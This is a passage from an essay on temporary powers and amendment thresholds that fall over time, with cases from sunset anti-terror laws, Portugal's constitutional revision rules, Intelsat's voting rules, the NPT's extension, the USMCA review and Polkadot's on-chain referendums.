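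Britain is a clear example of temporary powers becoming routine. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within days Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the police detain suspects for up to a week without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The powers were to last six months. Parliament kept renewing them, passed new versions of the act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and replaced it with a permanent law in 2000.

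Congress passed the USA Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

After the September 11 attacks, Canada's parliament created powers to arrest people preventively and to compel witnesses to testify in terrorism investigations, both for about five years. The authorities never used the power of preventive arrest and tried to compel testimony only once. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against an extension, and both powers expired. The opposition parties had a majority at the time, so the government did not control the renewal vote. Parliament restored the powers in 2013, when the government had a majority.

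The best American evidence that an end date can force a real review comes from one of the two Patriot Act powers that Congress had not made permanent. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of almost all Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011, when most of the public did not know about the collection. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise it. The power was due to expire on 1 June. The Senate majority leader tried to renew it unchanged but did not have the votes, and it lapsed for a day before Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection.

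The end date mattered there because legislators who wanted to keep the programme had to win a vote. If the power had been permanent, they would only have needed to block the reform bill, although the court's ruling might eventually have ended the programme anyway. The leak made 2015 different from 2011. Here, as in the renewals of Section 702, the end date gave legislators an occasion to act on information they had obtained in some other way.

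France tried to supply the information through a committee, but the majority that wanted the cameras could ignore its report. Drafters could give the evidence more weight by requiring a separate vote on each use of a power, or by letting a use continue only if it had met a standard set at the start. French legislators would then have had to justify the detection of abandoned objects by its own results.

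It is harder to establish whether an end date makes a power easier to pass, because nobody can observe how legislators would have voted without it. The end date in the Patriot Act reassured some members who were worried about civil liberties. However, the Senate passed the act by 98 to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, so it would very probably have passed without one. If so, the end date created later opportunities for reform with little downside. The critics' argument is stronger for a power that would have failed as a permanent law. In that case, the end date helps to create the power, and any later reform must be weighed against years of surveillance that would not otherwise have happened.

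The French trial may be an example, since parliament has still not made it permanent. Supporters have needed only enough votes for another few years at a time, and each extension has made the cameras more familiar. The French record fits the critics' account better than the American one. The first French renewal only prolonged the trial, but the second also widened it. The 2024 renewal of Section 702, by contrast, had a shorter term and somewhat tighter rules on FBI searches.

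More frequent renewal does not by itself improve the review. From 2005, British ministers could impose control orders on terrorism suspects, which could include long curfews and bans on using the internet. Parliament had to renew the power every year and did so each time, usually after a short debate in which members could accept or reject the renewal but not amend the law. After a general election brought in a government that had promised to review control orders, ministers replaced them in 2011 with a milder version that Parliament had to renew only every five years.

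## Portugal's constitution, which is easier to revise after five years

Portugal's constitution has no end date, but it becomes easier to revise as time passes. For five years after an ordinary revision, parliament can open another only if four fifths of its members agree. After that, a deputy can start one by submitting a draft. The threshold for starting a revision therefore drops in one step instead of a little each year.

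### Two votes and two thresholds

Articles 284 to 289 set the rules, and the Constitute Project's *Portugal 1976 (rev. 2005)* gives them in English. A four-fifths vote is needed only to open a revision before the five years have passed. Each change to the text needs a two-thirds vote, whether the revision is early or not. Both shares are of all deputies, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against. In the 230-member parliament, opening an early revision takes 184 votes and passing a change takes 154.

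A deputy can therefore vote to open an early revision and then reject every proposal in it. This carries some risk, because Article 284 does not limit the revision to the subject that prompted it, and blocking a change once the revision is open takes 77 deputies, whereas 47 are enough to stop it from opening.

Under the constitution, these early revisions are extraordinary, and only an ordinary revision restarts the five-year wait. Parliament can therefore make an urgent change in year four without delaying the ordinary revision allowed after five years.

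Once a deputy submits a draft revision, other deputies have 30 days to submit theirs. Parliament gathers the changes it approves into one law, which the president cannot refuse to enact. Article 289 forbids any revision during a state of siege or emergency. Article 288 lists fourteen matters that every revision must respect, including the republican form of government, citizens' rights, proportional representation, the independence of the courts, workers' committees and economic planning.

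Richard Albert divides time limits on constitutional amendment into two main kinds. Deliberation requirements control how long lawmakers spend considering a proposal, as Canada's 180-day rule does. Safe harbours forbid amendment for a period. The United States Constitution had one that protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808. Portugal's five-year wait is a safe harbour that a large enough majority can override.

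### The seven revisions

| Year | Kind | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Ordinary | Abolished the military's Council of the Revolution and created the Constitutional Court |
| 1989 | Ordinary | Let the state sell companies nationalised after the 1974 revolution |
| 1992 | Extraordinary | Let Portugal ratify the Maastricht Treaty on European Union |
| 1997 | Ordinary | Widened the use of referendums, among many other changes |
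| 2001 | Extraordinary | Let Portugal accept the International Criminal Court |
| 2004 | Ordinary | Gave the Azores and Madeira more autonomy |
| 2005 | Extraordinary | Allowed a referendum on a European treaty |

All three extraordinary revisions dealt with international commitments that the main parties did not want to delay. The 2001 revision came nine months before an ordinary one would have been possible. The extraordinary revisions were easy to open because the centre-right Social Democratic Party (PSD) and the Socialist Party together held 207 of the 230 seats in 1992 and 196 in both 2001 and 2005.

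The five-year waits before the later ordinary revisions ended in 1987, 1994 and 2002, but parliament did not revise the constitution until 1989, 1997 and 2004. The current window opened in July 2009, and no revision has been completed since. The PSD drafted one in 2010 (PSD's *Projecto de Revisão Constitucional* (2010)) and another with forty proposals in 2022 (PSD's *Um projeto de revisão constitucional realista, reformista e diferenciador* (2022)), but early elections ended both attempts. The lower threshold permits change but does not pressure parliament to make it.

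### Who can reach 154

Since the May 2025 election, the PSD has had 89 seats and its ally, the CDS–People's Party, has had 2, according to lisboeta.news' *Major parties reject Chega's constitutional revision bid* (2026). Chega, a far-right party founded in 2019, has 60 seats, the Socialists have 58, and the free-market Liberal Initiative has 9.

| Parties voting together | Seats | Can pass changes (154)? | Can open early (184)? |
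|---|---|---|---|
| PSD, CDS and Chega | 151 | No | No |
| PSD, CDS, Chega and Liberals | 160 | Yes | No |
| PSD, CDS and Socialists | 149 | No | No |
| PSD, CDS, Socialists and Liberals | 158 | Yes | No |
| PSD, CDS, Socialists and Chega | 209 | Yes | Yes |

The four right-wing parties can revise the constitution without the Socialists only because the five years have passed. During that period, the Socialists alone could stop a revision from starting. Now the Socialists and all the other parties outside the right have 70 seats together, and they need 77 to block a change.

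The parties holding the 160 seats are not a coalition, however. The Liberals have nine seats, and their leader, Mariana Leitão, refuses deals with what the party calls "the extremes", according to The Portugal Post's *Constitutional Reform Delayed to December 2026* (2026). The PSD can also seek a different two-thirds majority for each proposal. Carrapatoso (2026), in *O caminho (imprevisível) para a revisão constitucional*, notes that this could let it pass some measures against the Socialists' wishes, with Chega and the Liberals holding the decisive votes.

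### The revision planned for 2027

Chega submitted a draft revision on 7 May 2026. The PSD had already said that revision should wait until later in the parliament's term, and neither the PSD nor the Socialists would submit a rival draft.

The draft did not open a revision. At the end of May the speaker, José Pedro Aguiar-Branco, sent it to parliament's legal auditor because he doubted that it respected the limits on revision. According to Jornal Económico's *Chega faz aditamento ao seu projeto de revisão constitucional* (2026), the 30-day period for submitting other drafts begins only when the speaker admits the first one. The Socialists objected that he could only admit or reject the draft. Article 285 does not mention a legal review. If the speaker's reading is right, one official can delay a process that the constitution lets deputies start.

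In early June the PSD and Chega agreed to suspend the constitutional revision calendar until 30 December and to finish the revision by the end of the following parliamentary session. In July, Prime Minister Luís Montenegro, who leads the PSD, denied that he was negotiating with Chega over the revision and put the subject off until 2027 (RTP's *Montenegro nega negociações com o Chega para revisão constitucional* (2026)).

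The revision then became part of the bargaining over the 2027 budget, which Montenegro's minority government could not pass alone. The Socialists asked the PSD to promise that the revision would leave the Article 288 limits intact, and the PSD agreed, according to Executive Digest's *PSD promete manter limites materiais da Constituição* (2026). The PSD in turn tried to commit the Socialists to political stability while the revision lasted. The Socialists replied that no commitment made in 2026 would oblige them to let future budgets through, according to Tavares's *PSD tenta amarrar PS até 2028 com revisão constitucional* (2026).

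Montenegro said on 29 September that he was counting on the Socialists but would exclude nobody, and that he had agreed with Chega only on the timetable. Diário de Notícias' *Montenegro diz contar com PS na revisão constitucional mas sem excluir ninguém* adds that he gave a group led by Paulo Mota Pinto, a former constitutional judge, three months to prepare the PSD's draft.

By late November, the constitutional revision was set to start in January 2027. Chega's leader, André Ventura, wants parliament to approve it on 25 November 2027, according to *André Ventura desafia PSD e quer aprovar revisão constitucional* (Lourinho, 2026).

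Chega has since added a right to a full pension at 65 or after 40 years of contributions, to stop governments of any party from raising the retirement age. An ordinary law can change that age today. If parliament put Chega's rule in the constitution in November 2027, changing it would take 154 votes, and until November 2032, opening a revision would first take 184. A government elected in 2029 that could not afford the pensions might need Chega's votes to change the rule. A low threshold can therefore help to create lock-in if those who use it to make a change can raise the threshold for reversing that change.

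### Greece, Cape Verde and Brazil

Cape Verde, a former Portuguese colony, copied the Portuguese arrangement. Its National Assembly may revise the constitution five years after the last ordinary revision, or earlier if four fifths of deputies vote to start a revision. In either case, each change needs the support of two thirds of deputies. The Assembly has 72 deputies, so starting a revision early takes 58 votes and passing a change takes 48.

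Greece forbids revising its constitution within five years of the last revision, and no majority can override the ban. After that, one parliament must identify the provisions to revise, in two votes at least a month apart, and the parliament elected next decides on the new text. One of the two parliaments must approve the revision by a three-fifths majority (180 of 300 members), while the other needs only an absolute majority (151).

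Greece completed a revision in May 2008, so it could not complete another until May 2013. The ban covered the worst years of its debt crisis, when even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully have changed the constitution. Portugal's override avoids this problem if four fifths of its parliament can agree to use it. But because the Greek ban cannot be overridden, it better protects against a temporary coalition of large parties rewriting the rules for itself.

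Brazil lowered the threshold much further, but only once. Under its 1988 constitution, an amendment normally needs three fifths of each house of Congress in two rounds of voting. The constitution also scheduled one revision after five years, in which the two houses would sit together and an absolute majority would be enough. In 1993 that was 293 of 584 members.

Brazilian legislators filed thousands of proposals between October 1993 and the middle of 1994 but adopted only six amendments, one of which cut the president's term from five years to four. A corruption scandal over the federal budget distracted Congress, a general election was approaching, and left-wing parties boycotted the proceedings because they feared losing what they had won in 1988. Brazil has since passed more than 130 amendments under the normal, harder rule, so the threshold was evidently not the main obstacle in 1993.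 Opponents can also wait for a short window to close, as they could with the Meech Lake deadline, but they can't do this when a threshold is lowered permanently.

### Why a fixed supermajority can get harder to meet

In *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (2012), Rosalind Dixon and Richard Holden give a different reason for lowering thresholds. They argue that the same supermajority becomes harder to reach as the number of voters grows, and call this the denominator problem.

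If each voter's view of a proposal is partly a matter of chance and independent of the others', a small group will sometimes lean heavily one way by luck, while a larger group will match the average more closely. When average support is below the threshold, a larger group will therefore pass the proposal less often.

The United States had 13 states when its constitution took effect for all of them, and now has 50. The three quarters needed to ratify an amendment meant 10 states then and means 38 now. If each state independently has a 60 percent chance of ratifying an amendment, the chance that enough of them do so is:

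- about 17 percent with 13 states
- about 1.3 percent with 50 states

To bring the chance back to roughly where it started, the threshold would have to fall to 34 of 50 states, or 68 percent.

The effect reverses when support is above the threshold. If each state has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of success rises from about 75 percent with 13 states to 81 percent with 50. A larger voting body therefore hurts moderately popular amendments and helps very popular ones, which some designers might want.

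The assumption of independence is also doubtful. American states often follow national parties, so 50 of them may behave more like a handful of blocs. In a legislature with disciplined parties, counting blocs is probably more useful than counting members. Portugal's parliament shrank from 250 seats in the 1980s to 230, which should have made two thirds slightly easier to reach, but the number of large parties has since grown from two to three. The PSD and the Socialists could once open an extraordinary revision on their own, but together they no longer have even the two thirds needed to pass a change.

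Dixon and Holden's argument supports lowering a threshold as the electorate grows, but does not directly support lowering it as time passes. A threshold tied to the number of American states would have stopped falling in 1959, when Hawaii joined. Elapsed time is only a rough substitute for growth in the electorate, though a rule based on it is harder to manipulate than one under which admitting new members changes the threshold.

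### Rights that time should not weaken

An amendment threshold that falls over time is little comfort to people whom a constitution protects from the majority. They are often too few to form a blocking minority, and their opponents know how long to wait for the threshold to drop. A right that will hold for ten years but perhaps not thirty is also less useful to someone deciding where to settle or raise children.

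In December 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously rejected a measure on loss of nationality because it treated people who had acquired citizenship differently from citizens by birth. In response, Chega has drafted an amendment to Article 4 that would let the state withdraw nationality for fraud or for acts against its sovereignty and values (The Portugal News, 2026). Naturalised citizens cannot block the amendment themselves, so they depend on Article 288, the courts and parties that may want their help with something else.

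A drafter could let the threshold fall for institutions and economic policy but keep it fixed for a short list of rights, though that list is hard to write. Portugal's 1976 list included collective ownership of the main means of production, which the drafters considered as fundamental as free elections. By 1989 most of parliament disagreed, and two thirds of the deputies voted to replace that item on the list with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. This freed Portugal from a commitment it no longer wanted, but it also set a precedent for removing a right first from the list and then from the constitution.

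## Treaties with a date for renegotiation: Intelsat, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the USMCA

The parties to a treaty usually cannot outvote a government that refuses to change it, so a treaty can be harder to amend than a constitution. Some treaties therefore set a date on which the parties must negotiate or decide again. Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began under an interim agreement, which committed its parties to negotiate a replacement. The replacement cut the voting power of the strongest member. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had a term of 25 years, at the end of which its members made it permanent. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) reached its first review in July 2026, and the United States declined to extend it.

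### Who could block a decision in Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. It could have built a network alone, but a network that other countries joined willingly made better propaganda, and those countries had to allow ground stations on their territory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that American officials started Intelsat with a small group of allies. The officials expected the American technical lead to shrink, and they accepted a later renegotiation in return for a fast agreement that let them control the early decisions.

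Intelsat's interim agreement opened for signature in August 1964. Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up two years earlier, managed the network. Each member had votes equal to its share of the costs, which negotiators had based on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, a file of American government papers. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the founding shares.

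| Founding members | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, but the founding shares add up to 100 only with 61.0.

The United States had 61 votes, and the other members together had 39. Ordinary questions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone. On fourteen matters of greater importance, a proposal needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. None of these proposals could pass without the United States, but it also needed allies with at least 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so it had to persuade at least one European country as well.

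On four of the fourteen matters (the type of satellite for the first global network, budget categories, individual contracts and launches), the margin fell to 8.5 if the governing committee had not decided within 60 days of a proposal. To block a decision on these matters, opponents needed more than 26.5 votes before the drop and more than 30.5 after it.

| Members opposed | Votes | Can block at first? | Can block after 60 days? |
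|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France and West Germany | 20.6 | No | No |
| The same three with Canada and Australia | 27.1 | Yes | No |
| All European members | 30.5 | Yes | No |
| All European members and Japan | 32.5 | Yes | Yes |

After 60 days the total needed fell from 73.5 votes to 69.5, exactly enough to remove Europe's joint veto. The United States could then pass a decision with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, which it had insisted on bringing into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. The Europeans could not have blocked the decision by walking out either, because the United States and these three countries made up a quorum. The United States still needed more than one ally, because even Britain, the largest, had only 8.4 votes, just short of what was required.

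The lower margin applied only to decisions needed to get the first network running, which the members hoped to do by late 1967. Decisions on user charges and the terms for admitting new members always needed the full margin of 12.5. The limit was sensible because a long dispute over the type of satellite could have delayed the whole project, while a dispute over charges would have left the old charges in place.

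Forethought reports that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. We therefore cannot tell from the voting record how much the drop in the voting threshold mattered. Europe alone could delay a decision for only 60 days, so any effect would have come in the bargaining before a vote, as under Senator Harkin's plan for the filibuster.

Europe's position also weakened as Intelsat grew. When new countries joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers together could hold no more than 17 percent, which kept the American share above 50 percent. The margin required for a decision stayed at 12.5, and newcomers' votes could count toward it. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the European founders could no longer block a decision, even in the first 60 days, if everyone else sided with the United States. This is the opposite of Dixon and Holden's denominator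 problem, because growth gave the dominant member more partners to choose from.

### The renegotiation, 1969 to 1973

The interim agreement required its governing committee to report by 1 January 1969 on what should replace the agreement, and the report had to represent all shades of opinion. The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The parties promised to try to have the new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. Whatever its form, the new agreement had to protect members' investments and give every party a chance to help determine policy.

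None of this guaranteed a new agreement. The interim Intelsat agreement stayed in effect until a replacement took over, which avoided the gap that Madison feared but also favoured the United States, which would keep its majority if the talks failed.

The American government's first proposal, in October 1967, would have limited each member to 50 percent of the votes and required a two-thirds majority for every decision of substance. American officials expected their share to stay above one third for at least three to five years, which would have let them keep their veto for that time. A year later, European governments answered that no country should be able to block or impose a decision, alone or with one or two other large members.

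Doyle and Miller (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of papers for the American side, concluded that a permanent veto was unobtainable because the Europeans and others would object too strongly. They advised giving it up only in exchange for something, perhaps a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years. They also preferred a rule preventing one or two members from vetoing a decision to a cut in American votes, since the United States could almost always find a few countries unwilling to overrule it.

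The same papers recommended that each government have one vote at the conference, because a proposal for weighted voting would have looked like an attempt to dominate Intelsat. They also recommended a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions, because 63 countries with well-known differences were unlikely to reach consensus as the smaller group had in 1964.

The talks took 27 months:

- **February and March 1969.** The first conference settled its agenda and procedures. A preparatory committee then met three times to reduce the number of competing proposals.
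- **February and March 1970.** At the second conference, Japan and Australia put forward a compromise. A working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft.
- **April and May 1971.** The final conference agreed on the text. Governments needed a two-thirds majority to amend any part of the draft that was still unresolved.

The United States had one vote among almost eighty, so it could neither pass nor block an amendment to the draft by itself. But according to a note in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new agreement would take effect only after two thirds of the existing members had accepted it, and those members also had to hold two thirds of the old shares. The United States held more than half of the shares, so the agreement could not take effect without its acceptance.

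No other country had that power. In *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, English (1969) circulated a draft arguing that the new agreement could replace the old one even if some members stayed out, provided they received a fair financial settlement. One or two dissatisfied governments could not stop the new agreement, whereas two provinces stopped Canada's Meech Lake Accord. The new Intelsat agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target date.

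### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

Under the 1971 agreement, each member's share was based on its use of the satellites, but no governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. If the United States accounted for 52 percent of the use, it would lose 12 percentage points. On a board of twenty, each of the other governors would gain about 0.6 points.

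A decision of substance needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but on a board of twenty, seventeen other governors could still overrule it, so it needed three allies to block a decision. To pass one, it needed at least three other governors who together had almost 27 percent of the votes. These rules gave the Europeans what they had asked for in 1968.

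The United States made two other large concessions. Comsat lost its permanent role as manager, though it kept most of the work under a six-year contract. Doyle and Miller had suggested a guarantee of this kind in exchange for the veto, so a trade is plausible but not proven. The United States had also wanted a single worldwide network but accepted that members could set up separate regional ones. Intelsat's assembly could find that a regional network would cause serious economic harm, but it could not forbid the network.

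In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), the former head of the American delegation says that members argued for weeks over whether to add sanctions to that rule. Shortly before the interview, American regulators had approved private competitors to Intelsat. The lack of sanctions now helped the United States, which could go ahead even if the other members objected.

By 1969 the United States had most of what it had wanted from its early control of Intelsat, including a system of satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the Earth and so need only simple ground stations. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by July 1969 the network could carry pictures of the moon landing around the world. Later decisions mattered less to the American government, so it had less to lose by sharing control over them.

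Refusing to compromise had also become riskier. In 1964 European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network but lacked the technology. By the end of the decade they were planning their own satellites, and any member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. Washburn told Seavey that Comsat's managers saw that such an organisation had to evolve. He was recalling his own negotiation fourteen years later, so he may have made the concessions sound more willing than they were, but Doyle and Miller had reached a similar conclusion before the talks began.

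The concessions were also smaller than the fall from 61 to 40 percent suggests. Even without the cap, new members and changes in use would have reduced the American share. The agreement created an assembly where each country had one vote, but the board kept control of satellites, contracts and budgets. Doyle and Miller had advised giving such an assembly "anything we can to enhance its prestige" while leaving the basic decisions to the board.

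The duty to renegotiate guaranteed the weaker members a chance to negotiate, but their gains depended largely on what they could withhold. If the American lead had grown after 1964, the United States could have attended every conference, agreed to nothing and kept the interim terms. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a scheduled negotiation can transfer power after the balance has shifted, but weaker evidence that it can restrain a member whose advantage is still growing.

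### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The NPT took effect in March 1970. It allows five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons, and all the others promise never to acquire them. In return, the others have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a Non-Proliferation Treaty without an end date. Italy, West Germany and other countries objected to giving up nuclear weapons forever while their neighbours kept them. As a compromise, Article X required a conference after 25 years, at which members would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

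The decision on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed a majority of all the parties, not just of those voting. The treaty had 178 parties by the time of the conference, so 90 had to agree. The nuclear states had no veto. Article X did not offer immediate termination, but extension for a single fixed period would have given the treaty a definite end. The article also did not say what would happen if no option won a majority, and lawyers disagreed about the answer.

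At the conference in New York in April and May 1995, Canada proposed extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The proposal had more than a hundred co-sponsors, already enough for a majority. Indonesia and several other countries wanted successive periods of 25 years. The president of the conference, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid a vote that would expose the division. On 11 May the members accepted, without voting, that a majority for indefinite extension existed.

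They adopted the extension together with other commitments, which helped to win over the doubters:

- a stronger system of review conferences every five years
- a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996
- early talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons
- "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons worldwide
- a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which Arab states wanted because Israel was outside the NPT

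The results have disappointed many states without nuclear weapons. Governments completed the test ban treaty on time, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Thirty years after the conference, there was still no treaty on weapons material and no Middle East zone. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013 over the lack of progress on the zone, which Arab states regard as part of the bargain that extended the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insists that the indefinite extension did not entitle the nuclear states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

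The non-nuclear states mainly lost a future date on which the nuclear states would need their votes. The nuclear states made their 1995 pledges while the treaty's future was still open, which is good evidence that such a date had value. Members could still complain at later reviews, but they could no longer withhold renewal. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has the weapons has joined it.

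It is less clear that a fixed term would have brought disarmament closer. Most states without nuclear weapons benefit from their neighbours' promises not to build them, so they would have endangered themselves by threatening to let the NPT expire. The world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen by more than half since 1995, mainly because of American and Russian reductions after the Cold War. An approaching end date might also have encouraged some governments to prepare a weapons programme in case the treaty lapsed, much as Madison expected people to stop relying on property rights that were about to expire.

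The rules also made permanence easier to adopt than to undo. A simple majority could remove the end date in 1995, but restoring one would take an amendment approved by a majority of members, including all five nuclear states. If the members had instead chosen successive 25-year periods, the first would have ended in 2020. A drafter who wants each generation to review a treaty therefore has to rule out indefinite renewal, or at least require more votes for it than for another fixed term.

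### The USMCA review of July 2026

When the United States, Mexico and Canada renegotiated their trade agreement in 2017, American officials asked that it expire every five years unless all three governments renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected that companies could not plan around such a short term. The three governments agreed on a sixteen-year term, with a joint review after six years.

The USMCA took effect on 1 July 2020 for a term of sixteen years, so it runs until 2036 unless extended. At a joint review in 2026, each government has to state in writing whether it wants a new sixteen-year term. If all three do, the agreement runs until 2042, with the next review in 2032. If any one declines, the agreement stays in force, but the three must review it every year until they agree to extend it or it expires. Any country can also leave on six months' notice.

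A week before the review, Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, said that Mexico would formally request the extension. Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026) quotes him as saying that, at worst, the agreement would continue for ten years. That was the worst outcome of the review itself, but it left out the right to withdraw, which could end a country's membership much sooner. Ebrard noted that no country had given notice of withdrawal.

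The three governments met online on 1 July, and the United States refused to renew the agreement "in its current form". The statement by its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, which appears in WTAQ's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), cited shortcomings in the agreement and American trade deficits with both neighbours. The Trump administration also wanted to bring manufacturing jobs back to the United States, according to Lawder (2026), in *US declines to extend North American trade deal*. American officials had already held two rounds of separate talks with Mexico and planned a third for later in July. Canada was left uncertain about what came next, as Bergeron (2026), in *LeBlanc says Canada seeking clarity after U.S. opts for annual CUSMA review*, reported a few days later. (CUSMA is the Canadian name for the agreement.)

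The refusal strengthened the American position, because uncertainty hurts Canada and Mexico more than the United States. Both send most of their exports to the United States, while each buys only about a sixth of American exports. A carmaker that wants to sell to Americans may hesitate to build a factory in Ontario or Puebla if tariffs could return in 2036. It can avoid that risk by building in the United States, which is what the administration wants. The American government can therefore gain from an unsettled agreement even if its neighbours concede nothing. Separate talks add to this advantage by making it harder for Canada and Mexico to hold out together.

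Its leverage is limited because the agreement covers nearly $1.6 trillion of trade a year and many American companies depend on parts from both neighbours. The end date, 2036, is also distant, so a country that expects a more favourable American government before then may prefer to wait. Ebrard said after the refusal that Mexico was in no rush.

In July, Greer said he hoped to present options for renewing the USMCA by the end of the year (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump's trade czar says he hopes to give Canada CUSMA 'options'*, 2026). At the start of November, the agreement was still in force but had not been renewed. By then the United States was charging a 50 percent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026). In early December, Greer said the three countries might reach an interim deal at the coming G20 summit, though technical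 work could remain (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

The tariffs make it hard to tell how much of the pressure comes from the review. The United States imposed them while the agreement was in force, and it could have done so without a review clause. The clause adds a yearly chance to ask for concessions and a date on which the agreement ends if the United States does nothing.

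The USMCA can be extended only if all three governments agree. Under a majority rule like the NPT's, Mexico and Canada could have extended it over American objections. This would have removed the 2036 deadline but given them little security, since the United States could still have left on six months' notice.

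## Software that lowers its own approval threshold or stops working on a set date

On some blockchains, including Polkadot, software counts the votes in a referendum, lowers the approval threshold on schedule and carries out the result. Officials therefore can't block the result by failing to act, as Iowa's legislature did when it didn't organise the constitutional convention that voters approved in 1920. Some Bitcoin wallets similarly require fewer approvals after a delay. For years, Ethereum had a timer that slowed the whole network unless its users installed new software.

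A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers store in identical copies and extend by adding blocks of new entries. The computers have to apply the same rules, so changing a rule usually requires their owners to install new software.

A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to approve a transaction. Anyone can check the resulting signature without learning the key. If the holder loses the key, nobody can replace it.

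### How Polkadot's thresholds fall

Polkadot stores its own rules on the blockchain, so a referendum can replace them without waiting for anyone to install an update. According to Polkadot's help pages, the network automatically executes referendums that pass, so they are not suggestions to developers.

People vote with Polkadot's token, DOT, and can multiply their votes by agreeing to lock their tokens if they win. A token without a lock counts for a tenth of a vote, a token locked for a week counts for one vote, and a token locked for 224 days counts for six. To pass, a proposal must reach two thresholds at once, which Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov* defines as follows:

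- **Approval** is the share of votes in favour among all votes for and against, after applying the multipliers.
- **Support** is the number of tokens voting in favour or abstaining, without multipliers, as a share of all tokens in existence.

Votes against a proposal do not count towards its support. If they did, an opponent's vote could supply the last of the turnout the proposal needed to pass.

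Both thresholds fall during a decision period of up to 28 days. How fast they fall depends on the track, the set of rules for a given type of proposal. *Enum Curve*, a software documentation page from Parity Technologies, the company that builds much of Polkadot, lists three ways they can fall, which are a straight line, a series of steps and a curve with the formula K/(x + S) − T. Here x is the fraction of the decision period that has passed, and K, S and T are constants that set the curve's shape.

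The Root track is for the most powerful proposals, including changes to the network's basic software. According to Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov Origins*, a Root proposal needs 48.2 percent support and over 93.5 percent approval at the end of the first day. The support threshold then falls in a straight line to 25 percent on day 14 and almost zero on day 28. Two formulas reproduce these figures:

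support needed = 50% × (1 − x)

approval needed = 1/3 + 2/(9x + 3)

The approval formula is the curve with K = 2/9, S = 1/3 and T = −1/3.

| Day | Approval needed | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 48.2% |
| 7 | 71.4% | 37.5% |
| 14 | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| 21 | 53.8% | 12.5% |
| 28 | 50.0% | 0% |

These thresholds depend on how long the vote has been open, not on the age of the rule that the proposal would change. Every new proposal starts at the highest threshold, so a rule that has stood for ten years has the same protection as one that passed last month. The schedule resembles Senator Harkin's plan for the filibuster, which also lowered the threshold during a single dispute.

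By day 28 the Root track requires only a simple majority of the votes cast, with almost no minimum turnout, so the high early thresholds cannot protect a minority for long. A popular proposal can pass quickly, while opponents of a less popular one have four weeks to notice it and vote.

Polkadot's first governance system protected the existing rules differently, by tying the required majority to turnout. *Overview of Polkadot and its Design Considerations* (2020) explains that a public proposal needed a supermajority when few people voted, and that the requirement fell towards a simple majority as turnout approached 100 percent. The designers worried that a vote of 51 to 49 percent on low turnout might go the other way a month later. The present Root track gives up that protection at the end of the period. Another track, for urgent proposals that a body of technical experts has cleared, keeps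 some of it by always requiring at least 5 percent support.

A low minimum level of support makes it easier for a large token holder to take over an organisation that votes by token. Voters can also change the thresholds themselves. A bare majority on day 28 could pass new software with stricter requirements for later proposals, much as Chega could use Portugal's ordinary revision to protect a pension rule for years.

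### A referendum worked through

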